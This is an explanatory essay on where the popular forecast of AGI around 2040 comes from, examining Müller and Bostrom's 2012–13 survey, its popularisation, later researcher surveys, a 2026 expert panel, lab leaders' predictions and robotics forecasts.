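Most trained policies are still narrow. π0.5 was almost perfect on the LIBERO-PRO tasks it had practised but failed more than three-quarters of the time when the task changed. π0.7 and Zero-WAM are less limited, but they still rely on movements from their training and usually need a person to explain the new task.

"Narrow" is a poor description of a robot's body. The same Franka arm succeeded 30 times with π0.5 and 104 times with AMP1, so it was capable of far more than it did with π0.5. Hardware limits, such as a gripper that opens only 8.5 cm, restrict what a robot can physically do, but they don't determine how well it adapts.

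Whether a robotic system is narrow depends on what controls it. An arm with AMP1 can attempt a wide range of unfamiliar tabletop tasks and improve through its own practice, so it does fairly well on both coverage and autonomy of adaptation. It is too slow for most paid work, and its score of 26.4% on RoboDojo before practice is far from general competence. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that all of today's robots have narrow intelligence. There is no comparable real-world example for humanoids. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, but it relied on separately trained controllers to move the body.

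## Where the 2040 date comes from

The forecast of AGI around 2040 is based on people's opinions rather than measurements of machines. Its main source is a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford University, ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked researchers by what year there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2040.

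### What the survey asked

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because respondents might associate them with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They then gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of existing, choosing any year from 2012 to 5000 or "never". The assumption rules out events such as a war that halts research, so anyone who takes that risk seriously should expect somewhat later dates than the survey gives.

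The invitations went to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of its members were theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012. Its members mostly did technical work and believed the field should return to building general intelligence. The third group was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

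| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% year (median) | 50% year (median) | 90% year (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

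The paper's abstract gives the 50% date as 2040 to 2050, a range that covers all four groups. The year 2040 is the median of all the answers combined.

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* misreports the most-cited authors' medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the combined figures, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. The survey's own results page, on the PT-AI website, matches the paper. The error makes 2040 look like the median forecast of the field's most prominent researchers, which was actually 2050.

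### How four groups produced one date

Three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, yet the combined median is 2040. This is mainly because people from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who responded.

Seven people answered "never" to the 50% question. The other 163 gave a year, so the median is the 82nd answer when those years are ranked from earliest to latest. The paper doesn't list the individual answers, but an invented example that fits the group medians shows how the pooling works. Suppose 43 of the 72 AGI respondents and 39 of the other respondents gave 2040 or an earlier year. Those 82 answers would be just enough to put the median at 2040.

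If only 29 people from the AGI conferences had replied, as many as from the list of most-cited authors, with the same mix of opinions, about 17 would have answered 2040 or earlier, for a total of 56 out of 120. The median would then fall after 2040. Respondents to such surveys typically round to the decade (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*), so the next common answer could easily be 2050. The change in who replied would have moved the headline date by up to ten years.

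Leaving out the AGI conferences gives a firmer result. The other three groups together must have had a median between 2048 and 2050, because a combined median can't fall outside the range of the groups' own medians.

The 170 responses came from four lists that were convenient to survey, not from a random sample of AI researchers. Pooling them makes little sense because the relative sizes of the lists have no special meaning. The abstract's range of 2040 to 2050 is therefore a fairer summary than 2040 alone.

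### How to read the 10%, 50% and 90% years

A person's 50% year is not the year in which they expect something to happen. It is the point by which they think it is as likely to have happened as not. Someone who answers 2022, 2040 and 2075 gives HLMI:

- a 10% chance of arriving by 2022
- a 40% chance of arriving between 2022 and 2040
- a 40% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2075
- a 10% chance of arriving after 2075 or never.

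If the probability is spread evenly within each period, HLMI has about a 2.2% chance of arriving in each year from 2022 to 2040 and about a 1.1% chance in each year from 2040 to 2075. The chance that it arrives between 2035 and 2045 is then about 17%. Someone who accepts these odds should disagree that AGI will come "around 2040", because they think it will more probably come at some other time.

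The 10% and 90% years are 53 years apart, so the answers express much uncertainty. The 10%, 50% and 90% years also come from separate rankings, and no single respondent may have given all three. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that Müller and Bostrom collected probabilities but reported only descriptive statistics. They did not, for instance, fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves.

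Respondents also disagreed widely. The mean of their 50% years was 2081, which is 41 years later than the median. A few people gave extremely late dates, which raise the mean but barely affect the median. No answer could lower the mean as much, because nobody could choose a year before 2012.

Odds like these also go out of date. Suppose someone held them in 2013 and has learned nothing since, except that HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2026. The original odds gave it about a 19% chance of arriving by then. This person's new 50% point is halfway through the remaining 81%, where the original cumulative probability reaches about 59%, in roughly 2048. Real researchers have learned much more since 2013, above all how quickly language models have improved, which is a reason to expect HLMI earlier. The survey can't show how these two effects balance, because its respondents knew about neither.

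### Who replied

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objects that only 29 of the 170 responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from leading AI researchers, while the largest group worked in a specialism devoted to general intelligence. People who choose that specialism are likely to think the goal is within reach. Walsh's own survey used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence and got a median of 2061 from AI experts, against 2039 from readers of a news website. The blog Slate Star Codex made the same complaint, saying that Müller and Bostrom's sample had too many experts from "weird futurist conferences".

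Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied two of the groups they surveyed, and their invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Researchers who thought the subject was silly had little reason to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

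To check whether sceptics were missing from the replies, Müller and Bostrom randomly selected 28 people who had not responded, 11 from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed them by email to answer, and three did. The one from the conference gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from the most-cited group came out 25 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

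This check is too weak to be reassuring, because 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and they may have been the most sceptical. The researchers did not run the check on the AGI group, which they say "appears already biased in the opposite direction". In effect, they concede that the group behind the 2040 figure leaned towards early dates.

Still, the AGI group alone can't explain why the survey's dates are so early. The most-cited authors who replied gave a median date of 2050, so the surplus of AGI enthusiasts probably made the headline date only about a decade earlier. The larger unknown is what the other 71 authors on that list thought.

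An older poll that Müller and Bostrom reprint got very different answers from another audience. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended, 123 people estimated the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The two polls are not directly comparable, because simulating every aspect of intelligence is much harder than carrying out most professions.

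### "Never" and "most"

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians. This hardly affects the 50% question, because counting its seven "never" answers as later than any year would move the median only three or four places down the list. But 28 people ticked "never" for the 90% question. Including them would move the median from the middle of the 142 remaining answers to a point about 60% of the way through, so the 90% date would probably be later than 2075. Not all of these 28 people thought HLMI was impossible, since only seven ticked "never" for the 50% question. The others may have thought its probability would never reach 90%.

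Another result suggests that some respondents were careless or understood the questions differently. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet most of them must then have given a year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing.

The definition was vague as well. Müller and Bostrom admit that they should have specified what "most human professions" meant. Replacing actuaries counts as much as replacing shop assistants if the phrase means most entries on a list of occupations, but far less if it means the jobs that most people do. One expert also objected that nobody could say what a "typical human" is.

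As with OpenAI's definition of AGI, it is unclear how much physical work counts, but respondents do not seem to have been thinking much about robots. Only about 4% picked robotics as one of the approaches that might contribute most, compared with 48% for cognitive science. About 35% did pick "embodied systems", but Müller and Bostrom found no link between that choice and later dates. The 2040 date is therefore poor evidence about when robots will be able to do unfamiliar physical jobs.

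Later researchers changed the definition, so dates from different surveys are hard to compare. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) based its definition of HLMI on the earlier one but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Müller and Bostrom write that their aim was to "gauge the perception", and they did not offer 2040 as a sound prediction. They warn that AI forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever they are made, and theirs fell about 27 years ahead. Bostrom also thought that the answers gave too little weight to late dates. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell quote him on this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they defend the survey against a critic. They add that Bostrom's case for taking AI risk seriously never depended on HLMI being close.

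### The 2011 Oxford survey

Bostrom had asked a similar question at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. He and Anders Sandberg collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. For the 50% chance, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, so about three-quarters of respondents gave 2040 or later.

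The 90% date is 75 years later than in the larger survey. The definition may explain part of the difference. This poll required a machine that could replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. That is harder than doing the work of most professions, at least for mental work. The sample was also so small that replacing a few attendees could have changed the result noticeably. Sandberg and Bostrom call the poll informal and its respondents self-selected, and recommend taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

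They compare their results with a survey of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. The median year those respondents gave for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, was 2040. For research worthy of a Nobel Prize, it was 2045. All three surveys put roughly human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, partly because they drew on the same community. Müller and Bostrom note a significant overlap between the people at the 2009 and 2011 conferences, and AGI researchers were again the largest group in 2012.

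### How the median became an expectation

Some early popular accounts reported the survey carefully. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) said it showed that AI scientists strongly expected HLMI this century but thought the date very difficult to predict.

The 2040 date probably spread most through the second part of Tim Urban's essay "The AI Revolution", published a month later, in January 2015, on his blog Wait But Why. Urban quotes the survey question accurately and explains that a 50% year is the point after which a respondent thinks AGI is more likely than not to exist. But he calls the three medians the "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic" years, words that Müller and Bostrom had not used in the question. "Realistic year" sounds like a best guess about when AGI will arrive, whereas the respondents had given HLMI even odds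 of arriving by then. "Pessimistic" makes 2075 sound like a worst case, although a respondent who gave 2075 as the 90% year would still see a 10% chance that HLMI arrives later or not at all.

Urban also changed what the date referred to. A footnote expands HLMI as "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" and equates it with AGI, which the essay defines as AI at least as intellectually capable as a person "across the board". Survey respondents had estimated when a machine could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Such a machine might still be much worse than people at some things.

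The essay describes the respondents as "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences", but there were 170 responses, and 55 of them came from people on a membership list or a citation ranking. It calls the results "pretty similar" to those of a survey by the author James Barrat, in which two-thirds of respondents expected AGI by 2050. But Barrat polled people at an AGI conference, and the same community supplied the largest share of Müller and Bostrom's responses.

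Urban treated 2040 as the arrival date of AGI and added 20 years, his own rough estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence, to get 2060. He explains this calculation and calls the statistics speculative. Near the end of the essay, however, he writes that "The median expert put that moment at 2060", although Müller and Bostrom had not asked anyone for a date for superintelligence.

The essay reached a large audience. In the introduction to an interview with Urban, Y Combinator (2018) said that people had read his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox millions of times. In *Wait But Why*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, Melody Guan (2015) recommended the essay as "a perfect primer for the layperson". The advertising agency Ogilvy reprinted the passage containing the phrase "Median realistic year" in a report.

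Bostrom was more cautious when he described the survey in a 2015 TED talk. In the transcript, Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he gives the median as 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, and adds that "nobody really knows". But he also uses a stricter definition of human-level AI, changing "most" professions to "almost any job". Peter Haas (2015), in a short post about the talk, also titled *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, reported that according to Bostrom's polls "we will hit ASI by 2040 or 2050". Haas omitted the 50% probability and replaced human-level AI with superintelligence.

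The date still appears in popular articles. ZME Science gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and cites an analysis of 8,590 predictions, so the popular forecast is no longer based only on Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses.

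## What later surveys and expert panels forecast

Later surveys avoided the main fault of the 2012–13 survey by sampling people who had published AI research, whatever they thought of AGI. Their answers still range from the 2040s to the next century, depending on how the question is worded. An expert panel in 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, while some leaders of AI laboratories expect it within about three years. Most of these forecasts concern mental work, and forecasts for robots come from different questions put to different people.

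### Three surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

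Grace's team defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which required machines to carry out only most professions. "Every task" includes physical work, so someone who expected software to match people by 2035 but robots only by 2060 should have answered 2060. In the later surveys, respondents could ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and had to judge the feasibility of such machines, not their adoption.

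The team asked nearly the same questions again in 2022 and October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that the 2023 survey is, to their knowledge, the largest of AI researchers to date.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
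| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

These dates are not medians of people's answers. Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's points, which gives that person's probability that HLMI will exist by year $t$. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ people:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

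The headline year is the one in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. This method uses all three of a person's answers. It also includes answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom left out of their medians. When a respondent wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years, so that person's curve stays close to zero and lowers the average in every year.

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date moved by only one year. It then moved 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but this doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the added venues gave almost exactly the same date for HLMI as the others.

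Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that both surveys covered, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel, the dates moved an average of one year earlier, though 11 moved later. The contrast suggests that respondents had changed their general outlook on AI more than their view of any specific skill, although distant dates can also shift by more years than near ones.

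AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has a much better sample than Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts looked for the email addresses of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found 92% of them. It offered each respondent $50, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which would not particularly attract believers in AGI. People with over 1,000 citations were less likely to answer, but in these surveys citation counts made no significant difference to the forecast HLMI date.

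Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. This makes bias less of a concern, since few can have been enthusiasts promoting a cause. It also means that most gave a quick opinion on a question outside their daily work, in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

Forecasts varied widely with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group's forecast was only about 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences had no obvious technical reason to disagree by 44 years, which suggests that much of an individual's answer comes from something other than expertise.

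A fourth edition has taken place, but its results are hard to find. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that results from 2024 were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had listed none on its blog by January 2026. The 2047 date therefore describes opinion in October 2023, before most of the advances that make "narrow" a poor description of today's best models. In a different survey, which appeared in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). People can hold this view about policy whether they expect AGI within a few years or in several decades.

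### How the wording moves the date

Grace's team split respondents at random and gave the groups different versions of the same question. Half had to name the year by which HLMI would have a given probability. The other half had to give the probability that it would exist within a given number of years. Separately, some people answered about all tasks and others about all occupations. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, gives the plain medians for 2016:

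| What respondents had to estimate | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 10% chance | 15 years | 50 years |
| Time until a 50% chance | 40 years | 90 years |
| Time until a 90% chance | 100 years | 200 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 30% (40 years) | 3% (50 years) |

The answers in the "all tasks" column are inconsistent. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The two versions of the question are logically equivalent, and respondents were randomly assigned to them, so the groups probably did not hold such different views.

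The effect persisted in 2023. Respondents who named a year put the 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that earlier research on forecasting doesn't clearly show which version is more accurate.

Müller and Bostrom had also asked respondents to name years. When Grace's team asked that way in 2023, they too got 2040, from a far larger and less selective sample and for a more demanding kind of AI. The popular date therefore has better support than the 2012–13 survey alone provides. But the same population gave 2057 for HLMI when asked differently, and citing only that date would be as justified as citing only 2040.

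Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes the forecasts even more. The surveys define "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. Full automation should instead come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job.

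Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ, but they point to differences between the questions. Respondents who gave a date for all occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, though this could hardly explain a gap of seven decades.

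When asked in 2023 which job would be automated last, respondents most often named one in the "computer and mathematical" category, ahead of science and healthcare. They may have understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's, but programming and mathematics were among the fields where AI advanced fastest over the next three years.

The surveys also asked respondents how much of the gap to human-level performance in their own area had closed since they joined it, which gives an indirect way to estimate a date. If a quarter of the gap had closed in five years, closing all of it would take 20 years at that pace. The median projection from the 2023 answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years until HLMI and far from the 93 years until full automation. The HLMI date therefore looks more consistent with what researchers had seen in their own work, but this evidence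 isn't conclusive, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before AI can do everything.

Wording alone can move the answer by 17 or 69 years, so the exact year deserves little weight. Changes over time are more informative. The wording was nearly the same in 2022 and 2023, so the move from 2060 to 2047 reflects a real change of opinion, even if neither year is a good forecast.

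### An expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, whose forecasts proved accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

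The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work. A commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Its performance is compared with that of people in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is a high standard for mental work. An AI that beat nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants would still not meet it if it fell short in one other non-physical occupation, such as psychotherapy. The forecasts are also for the year when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute needs a rule like this to decide who was right, but experts may take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition.

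The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be wrong to conclude that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, because that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The overall probability for any year $t$ is

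$$P(\text{AGI by } t)=P(\text{AGI by 2100})\times P(\text{AGI by } t\mid\text{AGI by 2100})$$

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives by 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%, so their overall midpoint is later than 2047. Based on the experts' figures, AGI has only about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039, just before the popular date of 2040.

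These products are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 19%, with a median of 30%. Calculating the exact median would require each person's answers.

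Panelists also estimated how important AI will be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale for technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. They thus gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, well above the roughly 20% they gave AGI by 2039, so some experts apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

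Forecasters now expect AI to have a larger impact than they did before. Superforecasters who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 raised their expected level of impact from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts who answered both times raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. These estimates may rise further. In an earlier wave, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

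### A dispute over the panel's questions

In the first wave, panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match when that date arrived. The average expert's estimate for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, misleadingly reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

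Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, a panelist might be 51% sure that AI will advance so fast that everybody picks the rapid scenario, and otherwise expect nobody to pick it. That panelist's best guess at the vote is close to 100%, but 51% would better express their uncertainty, and the question doesn't make clear which to give. The institute accepted the objection and rewrote its report and announcement. According to the corrected report, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

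The critics also thought that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors correctly replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, but labelling so much progress "slow" may have led people to expect more progress, and the change of wording does not address this.

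The 2026 question about AGI avoids the first mistake because it asks for a probability. The 80% is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree in a future vote.

### Earlier dates from the AI laboratories

Leaders of AI laboratories give much earlier dates than most surveys. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

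His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an AI that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Many of their colleagues in the industry also think a major change is close. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to the statement, leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, writes that the laboratories are very close to AI that can outperform the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.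 Because the signatories chose to sign, their views may differ from those of a typical employee.

People at the laboratories have better information than most forecasters because they see models months before the public does. They also have stronger incentives, since their companies' value depends on investors believing that very capable AI is near. In addition, people who thought AGI was a century away would seldom have joined a company trying to build it. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for *Pacing the Frontier*, though, because its signatories want a way to slow their own industry down.

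Doubt about the methods has been greater outside the laboratories. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents were not asked for a date, although the result is often taken as a forecast that AGI is far away. A researcher could agree that larger versions of the models of the time would not be enough and still expect new methods within five years. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous, because laboratories keep changing how they train models and what tools they give them. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

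Experts disagree about timelines, and they don't divide neatly into optimistic companies and sceptical universities. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found disagreement even among 25 researchers close to the subject, interviewed in August and September 2025. All of them worked at frontier laboratories or had published on AI that improves itself.

### Different definitions or different expectations?

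Some forecasts differ because people define AGI differently, and others because people disagree about how fast AI will improve. Comparing the definitions can help distinguish the two causes.

| Who made the forecast | When | Includes physical work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers, all tasks | October 2023 | Yes | 2047 |
| Published researchers, all occupations | October 2023 | Yes | 2116 |
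| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | No | About 2057 overall; 2050 if AGI comes this century |
| Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | No | Later than 2047 overall |
| Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey | 2025 | No | 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | No | 2028 to 2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | No | Before 2028 |

The dates in the first five rows are for a 50% chance. Hassabis gave no probability in that report, and Legg gave his date a 65% chance.

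The panel's overall date is about ten years later than the researchers' 2047 date for all tasks, even though the panel excluded physical work and answered two and a half years after the researchers did. This suggests that definitions don't explain most of the disagreement, because leaving out physical work should make a forecast earlier. Much of this gap could come from how the questions were asked. Waiting for most of the panel to agree could add a few years to its date, and the researchers' date would have been 2057 if everyone had answered in terms of probabilities.

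The wide gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project's participants is harder to explain by differing definitions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as the participants' median for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. That is at least as demanding as the panel's definition, which allows AI to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each job. Yet the participants' date is roughly 27 years earlier, so the two groups must mostly disagree about how fast AI will progress. The participants chose to take part in a survey by an organisation known for expecting AGI soon, so they are no more representative than the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's sample. Still, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well on short-term questions as those who expected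 it later.

Definitions matter more for the dates from DeepMind. Legg and the panel could both be right, because he means an AI that can do what a typical person can do, while the panel means one that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every office job. They could agree on what a system can do in 2029 and disagree only on whether to call it AGI. Hassabis's forecast is harder to reconcile with the panel's, since a machine that could discover general relativity would probably exceed most professionals at nearly all mental work. If he is right about when that kind of AI will arrive, the panel's median is decades too late.

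Most forecasters have been moving their dates earlier. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Hassabis said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Forecasters who keep revising this way have probably been underestimating progress, and they could be expected to allow for the next revision in their current forecasts. But they may influence each other, and they are all reacting to the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

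### Forecasts for robots

Grace's surveys include some of the few dated forecasts by AI researchers for specific physical tasks. In 2016, respondents expected these before nearly all the hard intellectual ones:

| Task | 50% date, as forecast in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | About 2025 |
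| Drive a truck | 2027 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 |
| Write a best-selling book | 2049 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | About 2060 |

According to these forecasts, robots would fold laundry as fast as shop staff nearly three decades before AI could match the best mathematics students. That order was badly wrong. By 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while robots could fold T-shirts fairly reliably in laboratories but still struggled with harder garments.

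Respondents were still making a similar mistake in 2023. They gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do laundry within another ten years. A chart in Grace and colleagues shows that they expected a new task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house from a one-sentence instruction and without further help, to take machines more than ten years, but to come before producing publishable mathematics. Three years later, robots could connect rigid plugs inside a PC if the plugs were within easy reach, which is a small fraction of an electrician's job.

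The surveys define HLMI as AI that can do every task, and many respondents probably expected intellectual work such as mathematics or AI research to be the last obstacle. If they were too pessimistic about mental work and too optimistic about physical work, their 2047 date for HLMI may be much too late for AI that works inside a computer, but not too late for HLMI itself.

Roboticists were only slightly more cautious than other AI experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its results with Walsh's 2017 survey, in which roboticists gave a median of 2065 for a 50% chance of HLMI and other AI experts gave 2061. Walsh's definition of HLMI covered only most professions, so the roboticists may have assumed that the exceptions would be physical jobs.

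The expert panel's AGI date doesn't apply to robots, because its definition of AGI excludes physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute covered robotics in a separate wave. The panel's first wave also touched on household robots, which even in the slow scenario can make coffee and load dishwashers by the end of 2030, though more slowly than humans and with occasional human help. In December 2025, Metaculus users were a little more cautious, expecting around mid-2032 for household robots that can do various chores.

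Rodney Brooks prefers to say how early something could happen. In predictions dated 1 January 2018, he wrote that a robot able to get around almost any American home would not appear in a laboratory before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. He thought that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not come before 2028. He predicted that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. Such predictions are easy to check, but "not before 2030" would be correct whether the robots came in 2031 or never came. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because he makes rival wheeled robots.

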